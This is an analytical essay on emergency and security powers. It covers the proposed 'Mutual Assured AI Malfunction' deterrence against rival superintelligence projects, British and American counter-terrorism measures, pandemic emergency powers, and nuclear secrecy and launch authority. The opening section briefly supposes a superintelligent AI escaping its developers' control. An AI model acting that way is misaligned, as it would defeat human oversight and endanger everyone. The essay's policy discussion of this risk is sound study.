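Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, expect states to use force without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argue that a state which built an AI far more capable than people could use it to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would try to stop the project first. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state knows this, none will gain by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and say it already describes the major powers' position.

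The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked, but the comparison is weak in an important respect. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate if attacked, so it never has to carry out the threat while peace holds. Under MAIM, a government has to act before any attack, on its own estimate of what a rival's computers may soon be able to do. MAIM is therefore a system of preventive force, and it depends on the kind of intelligence that failed in Iraq.

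In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford stresses that states lack a clear threshold for sabotage, a reliable way to see that a rival has crossed it, and confidence that sabotage would work. AI improves gradually, a decisive advance may be a new method inside an ordinary-looking data centre, and engineers can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold adds that poor visibility could lead states to miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one.

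Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate some of this. They argue that large AI projects are hard to hide from determined spies, and they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that show which projects are harmless. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, defends deterrence as better than the available alternatives. Inspections and the other proposed measures would lower the danger of a mistake. But rivals who can agree on inspections and on what counts as a harmless project have already agreed on much of what a treaty would contain, and the threat of sabotage is most dangerous where no such agreement exists.

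Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, is the nearest precedent for sabotaging a rival's data centres. Independent analysts estimated that it disabled about a thousand machines. Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. Journalists traced the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government officially admitted responsibility, so neither had to defend the operation before voters or a court. American law requires the president to approve covert action in writing and report it to the intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances the president may limit the report to eight congressional leaders. A campaign against a nuclear-armed rival's data centres could begin under the same rules, and most legislators might learn of it only when the rival retaliated.

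## Emergency powers and suspended rights

A government that fears a catastrophic attack can also act at home, against suspects or the whole population. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, most constitutions with emergency provisions let the executive restrict movement, assembly and strikes, and censor the press. Police often gain the power to search homes without a warrant, and in many countries the head of state may issue decrees. Human rights treaties permit such measures under certain conditions.

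### When a government may suspend rights

Derogation is the formal, temporary suspension of some human-rights duties. The rules come mainly from the European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 173 states have ratified, according to *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021).

| | International Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 |
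|---|---|---|
| When | An officially proclaimed public emergency "which threatens the life of the nation" | War or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation" |
| How far | Only as far as the situation strictly requires | The same |
| Rights no government may suspend | Life; freedom from torture, slavery, imprisonment for debt and retroactive punishment; recognition as a person before the law; freedom of thought and religion | Life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war; freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment |
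| Whom the state must notify | The UN Secretary-General | The Secretary General of the Council of Europe |

Personal liberty is on neither list of protected rights, so a state may sometimes detain people without trial and still comply with both treaties. The Siracusa Principles, a non-binding interpretation of Article 4 that legal experts drew up in the 1980s, say that no emergency can justify detaining someone indefinitely.

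"Strictly required" means the measure must be necessary and proportionate. British judges have asked whether the aim is important enough to limit a basic right, whether the measure is rationally connected to the aim, and whether it restricts the right more than it needs to. A nationwide night curfew after riots in one city would probably fail on the last question, because a curfew in that city would be enough.

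The European Court of Human Rights defined a threat to the life of the nation in *Lawless v Ireland* (1961) as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and endangers the organised life of the community. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, added that the danger must be actual or imminent and that ordinary measures must be plainly inadequate. It rejected the Greek military government's claim to face such an emergency. The court has applied the definition less strictly than its wording suggests. In *Lawless* it accepted Ireland's claim over a low-level campaign by the Irish Republican Army, and in later cases it gave governments a wide "margin of appreciation", meaning that it largely trusts their judgement about whether an emergency exists.

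Imminence is the hardest condition to meet for a government that reasons from the worst case. Under the Siracusa Principles, states may not suspend rights "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Britain's response to the attacks of September 2001 tested how strictly judges would apply that limit.

### The Belmarsh case

In 1983 an English court held that the Home Secretary could detain a foreigner awaiting deportation only for as long as the deportation reasonably took. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not deport anyone to a country where he faced a real risk of torture, however dangerous he was. Together, these rulings meant that if the British government suspected such a person of terrorism but did not charge him with a crime, it could neither deport him nor keep him in prison.

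Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 allowed the Home Secretary to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without charge if he certified them as suspected international terrorists. To certify someone, he had to reasonably believe that the person endangered national security and reasonably suspect them of terrorism, which included supporting a terrorist group. Because this power probably breached the right to liberty in Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, he also made an order derogating from that right. None of the other 44 members of the Council of Europe derogated.

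Parliament passed the act within about a month, and on 19 December 2001 the authorities detained eight of the nine men who later brought the case. They held most of the men in Belmarsh prison in London. Detainees could leave at any time if another country would take them, and two left for Morocco and France. The others feared ill-treatment abroad. Detainees could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court that examined evidence neither they nor their own lawyers could see.

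On 16 December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled eight to one for the detainees in *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department*. Lord Bingham gave the leading opinion.

The detainees first argued that there was no emergency within the meaning of Article 15. Ministers had said in October 2001 that they had no immediate intelligence of a specific threat to Britain, and officials would not suggest when the danger might end. The Attorney General answered that an attack could be imminent if a group able and willing to commit one might strike at any time without warning. On that reading, an attack can be called imminent without evidence that it is close.

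Lord Bingham accepted, with misgivings, that there was an emergency. He reasoned that if Ireland could derogate over the events of 1957, Britain could do so in the much more dangerous situation after September 2001. He also thought that predicting what terrorists might do was a political judgement, on which ministers would have been irresponsible "not to err, if at all, on the side of safety". The Attorney General had declined to show the Lords the secret evidence, so Bingham accepted largely on trust that the nation's life was in danger. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had also complained that the government had not given Parliament enough evidence to justify the derogation.

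The detention power did not survive, because the judges examined the measure much more closely than the threat. The commission had heard that more than a thousand people from Britain had attended training camps in Afghanistan in five years, and a committee of senior politicians later learned that nearly half of the suspects were British. The act did not allow the government to detain British suspects indefinitely without trial. Lord Bingham saw no reason why the authorities could not manage foreign suspects by other means if they could manage British ones that way. When the commission released one detainee on bail, it confined him to his home with an electronic tag, five telephone checks a day, no computer and almost no visitors.

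Letting detainees leave the country also made little sense as a security measure, because a man too dangerous to be free in London could, under the act, move to France and plan attacks from there. Lord Bingham concluded that the government had used an immigration power to deal with a security problem, and so had left some dangerous people free while imprisoning others who might intend Britain no harm. The measure was disproportionate, and it discriminated by nationality. That breached Article 14 of the Convention, an article from which Britain had not derogated.

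The Attorney General argued that elected politicians should decide such matters. Lord Bingham replied that independent judges are part of a democratic state, and that Parliament had told them to apply the Convention by passing the Human Rights Act 1998. The judges quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. But the declaration did not strike down the statute, so most of the men stayed in detention until March 2005. Parliament then replaced the power with the Prevention of Terrorism Act, as the case note *A. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005) records. Under that act, ministers could impose "control orders", restrictions similar to strict bail, on both citizens and foreigners.

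### Lord Hoffmann and the life of the nation

Lord Hoffmann reached the same result by denying that there was an emergency. He accepted that terrorists were probably planning serious attacks, but he distinguished the lives of a nation's people from the life of the nation, by which he meant its institutions and values. The Spanish Armada and Nazi Germany had threatened the life of the nation, but terrorists could kill many people without threatening it, and he had "no doubt that we shall survive Al-Qaeda". He thought laws that allowed indefinite detention were a greater danger to the nation. He declined to rely on discrimination because he did not want to suggest that locking up British suspects as well would solve the problem.

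Lord Hoffmann's distinction prevents a government from treating every mass murder as a threat to national survival. It is less clear how it would apply to a nuclear bomb in central London, which could destroy Parliament and much of the government. He did not need to say how much damage institutions can take before the life of the nation is at stake, and his confidence rested on his judgement of how much harm al-Qaeda could do. The distinction therefore limits the use of worst-case claims but does not rule them out.

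In 2009 the European Court agreed with the majority that there had been an emergency and that the detention was disproportionate. It added that a state need not wait for disaster before acting. Suicide bombers had killed 52 people in London in July 2005, so the Attorney General had been right that an attack could come without warning. But three of the four bombers had been born in Britain, so the detention power, which covered only foreign nationals, could not have stopped them. Parliament and the courts also kept working after the attack.

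### The secret collection of American phone records

The British government had to defend its detention power in public from the beginning, but President Bush acted in secret in October 2001 when he authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. In May 2006 the American government moved the programme under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and then heard only the government's side. The new legal basis was Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the main American counter-terrorism law of 2001, which allowed the FBI to demand business records relevant to an authorised investigation. The government argued that everybody's records were relevant because analysts could find unknown terrorists' calls only by searching the whole collection.

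The court renewed its order about every ninety days, according to the official summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). Telephone companies handed over, every day, the numbers that called each other and the time and length of each call, though not what people said. Intelligence Community News' *Privacy Board releases its 234-page report, with a dozen specific recommendations* explains that one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism before an analyst could search for it. Analysts could then follow its contacts for up to three steps. If every number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would reach:

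75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 numbers

Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, but many House members voted in 2011 without having seen the classified paper that described the programme. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a copy of a court order showing that it did.

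Congress and the public could now discuss the NSA's telephone records programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, reviewed it in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). A majority of the board's five members found that the programme had no viable legal basis and should end. Most of the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the government collected them, and the law allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report on NSA Massive Metadata* quotes the board's statement that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

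Two members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. Supporters compared the programme to insurance and pointed out that the records could also reassure officials that a foreign plot had no accomplices in America, a benefit not included in a count of foiled attacks. But seven years without a clear success is evidence that the programme did little to prevent attacks, though it does not prove that the records would never have helped.

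In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise bulk collection, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the telephone companies. The NSA could still request records connected to approved targets, and in 2017 it received about 534 million records from 40 targets. It deleted its collection in 2018 after finding that companies had sent records it had no right to hold. The oversight board reported in 2020 that the reformed programme had cost about $100 million in four years and led to one significant investigation. The programme's legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

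| Test | British detention power, 2001–2005 | American phone records, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The law was public, but much of the evidence against individuals was secret | Secret until the leak of June 2013 |
| Open to dissent | Yes | Hardly, since few people knew what to oppose |
| Authorised by a legislature | Yes | No until 2006; after that only through a law whose use was secret |
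| Reviewable by a court | Yes, though the process took three years | From 2006, by a court that heard only the government |
| Limited in time | Yes, with a final expiry date in November 2006 | Ninety-day orders from 2006, renewed for seven years |

The court orders show that a time limit achieves little on its own. The judges had to approve the programme about thirty times before 2013, but nobody appeared before them to argue for ending it.

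### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

Individual cases such as Belmarsh and the phone records cannot show how often emergency powers do lasting harm. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They combined records of declared states of emergency with expert ratings of each country's democracy, and allowed for differences in economic development and inequality. Democracies under a state of emergency were 59 per cent more likely to decline than those without one. In a later version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, the figure is 75 per cent.

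These figures are relative. If 4 out of 100 democracies without an emergency declined in a given period, a 75 per cent increase would mean that 7 out of 100 declined during an emergency, so most would still be intact. The difference between the two versions suggests that the size of the effect depends on the choice of data and method.

The number of declines is also small. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), a summary by the same researchers, counts 54 cases in which a democracy substantially eroded or broke down. Where serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy later collapsed in 86 per cent of cases. This figure covers only countries that were already declining, so it excludes emergencies that ended harmlessly.

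These results show that emergencies accompany democratic decline, but not how much of it they cause. An insurgency or attempted coup could lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy in other ways. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to make that easier. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's government had put pressure on judges and newspapers before the failed coup of 2016. Under the emergency that followed, it jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil society groups. The decline began before the emergency, but it could hardly have moved so fast without emergency decrees. This fits Lührmann and Rooney's comparison of emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

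Counting emergency declarations also misses governments that take similar powers without declaring an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute's summary of a five-country comparison by Dagan and Benvenisty (2026), *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, describes a series of presidential orders in India as undeclared rule by decree. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding the growth of the state's security apparatus and encouraging populist politics. If that is right, a country can suffer much of this harm without declaring an emergency.

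### What governments did during the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers a rare chance to compare many governments facing the same danger at about the same time. Edgell and colleagues, most of them at the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which measures democracy worldwide, tracked 144 countries from March to December 2020. They counted a lockdown as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or brutally enforced. Postponing an election was not automatically a violation either, because international law allows such limits if they are proportionate.

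| Violation of democratic standards | Countries, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures without a time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discriminatory measures | 24 |
| Breaches of rights that no state may suspend | 11 |
| Widespread abusive enforcement | 6 |

Only 14 countries had no violations. Autocracies committed more on average, but democracies committed them too. The figure for media restrictions probably overstates the pandemic's effect, because the researchers could not always separate new restrictions from old ones.

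Governments often defended such measures as necessary to save lives. Edgell and colleagues combined the violations into an index from 0 to 1 and compared it with reported Covid-19 deaths in 138 countries, controlling for health spending, population age and other differences. They found no significant relationship (p = 0.52). Their central estimate implies about 31 per cent fewer deaths at the top of the index than at the bottom, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 78 per cent fewer to more than twice as many. These results do not show that violations saved lives, though a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. They also do not show whether lawful lockdowns worked.

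Countries that restricted the media more reported fewer deaths, perhaps only because their governments could hide deaths more easily. Excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level, is harder to hide. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that it was lower in more democratic countries. Richer public services or greater trust in government might explain part of that result, but the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that autocracies handle emergencies better.

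*Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that formal derogations helped to temper abuse in states whose democracy was not already declining, but did not always protect people in other states. The derogations may not have caused this, because governments that notify an international body may be more law-abiding to start with. Still, the finding counts against the idea that openly suspending rights is usually the first step towards abusing them.

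### Emergencies that do not end

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from becoming permanent. A Senate committee had found in 1973 that the country had been under a declared emergency since 1933, and that four proclamations still let presidents use about 470 special legal provisions. Under the act, an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. Congress is supposed to consider ending each one every six months.

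US presidents have found it easy to renew national emergencies. About fifty were in force at the end of 2025. The oldest dated from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government assets during the hostage crisis in Tehran. The emergency President Bush declared on 14 September 2001, three days after the 9/11 attacks, let him call up reservists and keep more military officers than the law normally allows. Every president since has renewed it, most recently President Trump in September 2025.

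The total makes American government look more exceptional than it is, because most of these emergencies allow sanctions against foreign governments, companies or individuals. Few Americans notice them, but each declaration can make available other powers from the more than one hundred in federal law, and Congress has little control over renewal. The 1976 act originally let both houses end an emergency by majority vote. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not override the executive this way without passing a law. Congress then changed the procedure, and the president can now veto its decision, which is why the 2019 votes against the border emergency did not end it.

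Governments can also end an emergency and keep many of its powers. France's parliament extended the state of emergency of November 2015 six times. Before it expired in November 2017, a new law made versions of several emergency powers, including house searches and limits on suspects' movements, part of ordinary policing. Judges now had to approve the searches in advance, which was an improvement, but opponents of the powers could no longer rely on them expiring.

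### Emergencies that did end

Many pandemic powers disappeared. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) found in *Pandemic Backsliding* that violations came mostly early in the pandemic and then declined. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* reports that 83 states had no violations or only minor ones in the second quarter of 2021, up from 48 a year earlier. Courts and parliaments in many democracies weakened or overturned emergency measures, and sometimes made governments withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules. Elections also recovered. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* counts 80 elections postponed between February 2020 and February 2022, and about twice as many held on schedule.

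Finland declared a state of emergency in March 2020 and ended it three months later. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 set a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers, and the government let them expire. However, ministers had imposed many lockdown rules under an older public health law, often before Parliament could vote. In the United States, Congress passed a resolution ending the national Covid-19 emergency, and President Biden signed it in April 2023. Hungary's government instead replaced its pandemic emergency in 2022 with a new one based on the war in Ukraine, and continued to rule partly by decree.

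A legislature can sometimes end emergency rule within hours. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, claiming to protect the country from "anti-state forces", and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Members climbed fences to get inside, and all 190 who reached the chamber voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. The constitution required him to obey a majority vote, whereas an American president could have vetoed it.

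The pandemic powers were also easier to end because almost everyone felt the restrictions and could see infections and deaths falling. The British detention power affected a handful of foreigners, and few Americans knew the government held their phone records. Both measures responded to the threat of an attack that might come at any time, so officials had no falling count they could use to judge when to stop.

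## Nuclear weapons: secrecy and decisions left to a few

Since 1945, American decisions about nuclear weapons have been made largely outside ordinary politics, without any president having to declare an emergency. An ordinary law made most knowledge about the weapons secret, and a series of executive decisions gave the president sole power to use them.

### Information that is secret from the start

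In the months after Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The first proposal, the May-Johnson bill, would have given the military an important role, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb became political activists to oppose the bill, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. They preferred Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which President Harry Truman signed in August 1946. It moved the whole programme from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians whom the president appointed.

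The scientists won civilian control, but they also got a severe secrecy rule. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), a committee added the rule to McMahon's bill in April. It covers "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. The act calls this information Restricted Data, and it stays secret until the government releases it. Under most other classification rules, a document becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. A Physics World review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy explains that the statute can be read as making weapons information "born secret", whoever produces it. On that reading, if a physicist with no government job worked out a bomb design at home, the design would be a state secret.

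*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine young physicists in Philadelphia who wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile. The manuscript soon became a test of how freely anyone could discuss nuclear weapons.

Congress openly debated and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so nuclear secrecy has a more democratic origin than most government secrecy, which rests on presidential orders. *Security Classification of Information* describes the 1946 act and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. But the act kept secret the facts that later votes would depend on. A small joint committee received secret briefings, and other members of Congress mostly had to rely on its judgement.

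### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes a top-secret meeting at which congressmen decided to press the defence secretary for information and debated whether they could trust the leading physicists. Over the next five months, a small group of officials and advisers decided whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

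The Atomic Energy Commission first consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. In October all eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six warned that the weapon might become an instrument of genocide, and argued that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to answer a Soviet attack. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon. The advisers also asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy. The commissioners then voted three to two against going ahead, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff and McMahon pressed for the hydrogen bomb.

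Truman referred the question to the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. By a later account, he asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, heard that they could, and replied that the United States had no choice. He announced the decision the same day. Congress funded the work but never voted as a whole on whether to develop the weapon. Newspapers had discussed the project since November, but only because a senator had mentioned it on television. That spring the commission made *Scientific American* cut an article on the subject by the physicist Hans Bethe, and officials had 3,000 printed copies burned.

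Truman asked a possibilistic question, whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. The advisers had asked whether a Soviet hydrogen bomb would leave America worse off if America already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate, and knowing that the Soviets could build one did not answer that. Truman's decision may still have been right. Soviet scientists were already working on such a weapon, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would not have reciprocated American restraint. Open debate might not have changed the outcome, but it would have let people outside the government examine the reasons.

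### How the president gained sole authority

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), written for the Federation of American Scientists, uses declassified papers to reconstruct the history of the power to order a nuclear attack. The army drafted the order to bomb Hiroshima, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Truman did not issue it, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described his part as "noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. He told his cabinet that killing another 100,000 people was too horrible to contemplate.

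Truman kept control of nuclear weapons to restrain the military. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September, the National Security Council formally left the decision to use them to the president.

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began before the United States could launch one quickly. In 1948 a single American bomber could need up to five days to take off, and the air force planned on 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. The short flight time of missiles therefore helps to explain why sole authority has lasted, but not how it began. Truman thought the weapon was too terrible for soldiers to treat as an ordinary one, a motive close to the opposite of claiming that the nation's survival required an all-powerful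 president.

Fear of a surprise attack changed the purpose of the system in the 1950s. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they could not reach him in time. Adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy in 1961 that a subordinate commander who faced substantial Soviet military action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

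Until 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, so China could have been destroyed for an attack it had not made. President Lyndon Johnson revised the orders after all the advisers at a meeting in October 1968 recommended it. The last known advance permission ended in 1992, and the first documents proving that such permissions had existed became public only in 1998. So for decades, Americans who believed that only the president could start a nuclear war had no way of finding out that they were wrong.

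### How a launch order works

The US president today can order the launch of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service. If sensors detect an attack, military leaders brief the president in an emergency conference and set out the options. The president chooses one, proves his identity with a code, and sends the order to the Pentagon and the command that controls the weapons. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine perhaps half that. Some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, once time is allowed for the other steps.

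The president can also order a first strike when no attack is coming. The main safeguard is that officers must refuse an illegal order. Knight-Boyle finds this safeguard strongest at the top of the chain of command, where senior commanders can see the warning data and ask questions. Launch crews in underground bunkers know almost nothing about why an order was given and have to trust their superiors. Greg Weaver, a former official of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he worries more about an erratic president in wartime, when many more strikes could be defended as lawful, than about one who goes mad on a quiet day.

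Sole authority does poorly on the five tests. The policy is public and anyone may criticise it, but the war plans are secret. Congress has never passed a law saying that one person should decide alone, a court could not intervene within ten minutes, and the power has no end date. President John F. Kennedy saw no logical reason why the decision should be his. In 1962 he told the Danish foreign minister that "history had given him this power".

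### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The article's author, Howard Morland, was a journalist without a security clearance who had worked out the bomb's basic principle from unclassified sources and interviews. He wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about weapons. The government argued that, under the secrecy law, public facts could become Restricted Data when someone put them together.

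Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the weapon would take a large industrial effort. But he reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe the right to free speech, whereas wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would leave nobody with any rights.

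The court's reasoning matches Schmelzle's argument about survival as the condition of every other value. The court weighed a loss of liberty that was certain against the worst possible result of publication, but did not consider how much publication would increase the chance of that result. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, so only a country that could already build an atomic bomb could have used Morland's article to build a hydrogen bomb. Few countries could, and most of them had physicists capable of working out the same principle.

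In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped its case. The appeal court dismissed the case as moot, so it ended "without a definitive ruling" (Wikipedia, *Born secret*). *The Progressive* published the article that November, after an injunction that had lasted about six months. It is still unsettled whether the constitution allows the state to own an idea that a private citizen works out.

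### Scarry on nuclear weapons and consent

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that these arrangements cannot be repaired, because the weapons themselves are incompatible with democracy. She holds that a people consents to war first through its legislature, which the American constitution requires to debate and declare war, and then by fighting. A government with conventional weapons needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and if enough of them desert or disobey, the war stops. Scarry reads the constitution's Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, as guaranteeing that military power is spread across the population in this way.

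Nuclear weapons remove both checks, because a president and a few crews can kill millions of people before Congress meets and without the agreement of a large army. Scarry concludes that a country with such weapons is a monarchy in the matter that counts most, however democratically it decides on schools and taxes, and that the constitution requires it to give them up. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, makes the related claim that routine reliance on nuclear weapons gives states a feeling of stability abroad while undermining their liberal identity at home.

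Scarry's strongest argument is that every tyrant has needed many willing helpers, while a nuclear state needs very few. Her constitutional argument is weaker. Few lawyers read the Second Amendment as she does, and Congress's control over going to war has also weakened where nuclear weapons play no part. Congress last declared war in 1942, and the 2026 war against Iran began without its authorisation. Voters have also repeatedly elected legislators who fund the arsenal, so they have consented in a general way to owning the weapons, though not to any particular use of them.

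### Does deterrence need speed?

Defenders of sole authority reply that nuclear weapons prevent war only if an enemy is sure of retaliation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that deterrence depends on the military acting as soon as the president gives a legal order. If the president needed a second person's approval, an enemy might hope to kill that person, or to strike while the two argued.

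This is a good reply about retaliation, though even there the need for speed is easy to overstate. Submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so a president could wait and still retaliate. The former defence secretary William Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert because the United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War. Weaver answers that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when technicians restart them, and that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first would be tempted to strike. The Congressional Research Service reports another argument for prompt launch, that a president today would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack.

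None of this justifies letting one person order a first strike, because there is usually time to consult Congress when no missiles are on their way. Knight-Boyle objects that it is hard to define a first strike in a war already under way, and that giving an appointed official a veto over an elected president would raise its own democratic problem. The second objection applies to a veto by the secretary of defence, but has much less force against a vote in Congress.

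### Does secrecy stop other countries?

The case for keeping weapon designs secret is that a published blueprint saves a hostile state years of work, and nobody can make it secret again. France's experience gives this some support. The country tested an atomic bomb in 1960 but needed eight more years to produce a hydrogen bomb, partly because its scientists took a long time to find the right principle.

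Secrecy has achieved less for simpler atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. American voters knew much less about the weapon than Stalin did. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists to design an atomic bomb without access to secrets, and within about three years they had a design that experts thought would work. Making enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium is a greater obstacle than designing the bomb, and it takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can often find.

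The non-proliferation argument supports keeping detailed designs secret, but not hiding the number of weapons, the existence of advance launch permissions or the health effects of testing, because knowing these things would not help anyone build a bomb.

### Fallout and the test ban

Testing broke the secrecy because it left physical evidence that the government did not control. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread radioactive dust over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill and one died that year. Japanese petitioners collected more than 30 million signatures against nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission took almost a year to publish a detailed account of the fallout.

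Scientists outside the weapons programme could study the danger themselves, without security clearance. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth. From 1958 a committee of scientists and citizens in St Louis asked parents to send in their children's milk teeth, and it eventually collected about 300,000. Its first results, published in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen in children born during the early 1950s. Parents could understand this finding even if they could not judge claims about deterrence.

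The chemist Linus Pauling had gathered the signatures of more than 11,000 scientists against nuclear testing. In November 1961, tens of thousands of American women left their homes and jobs for a one-day protest. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The US Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19.

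Protest was one cause of the test ban treaty. Another was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had frightened both governments, and each also hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. The treaty moved testing underground, which removed the evidence that had mobilised people. The protest movement shrank, although the United States conducted most of its tests after signing.

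### The nuclear freeze

The next large movement against nuclear weapons began in 1980, when the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying them. It gained a mass following in response to President Ronald Reagan's arms build-up and officials' remarks about surviving a nuclear war, rather than to fallout. Up to a million people marched in New York on 12 June 1982, and that November voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze proposal on the ballot approved it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but the Senate rejected a freeze that autumn.

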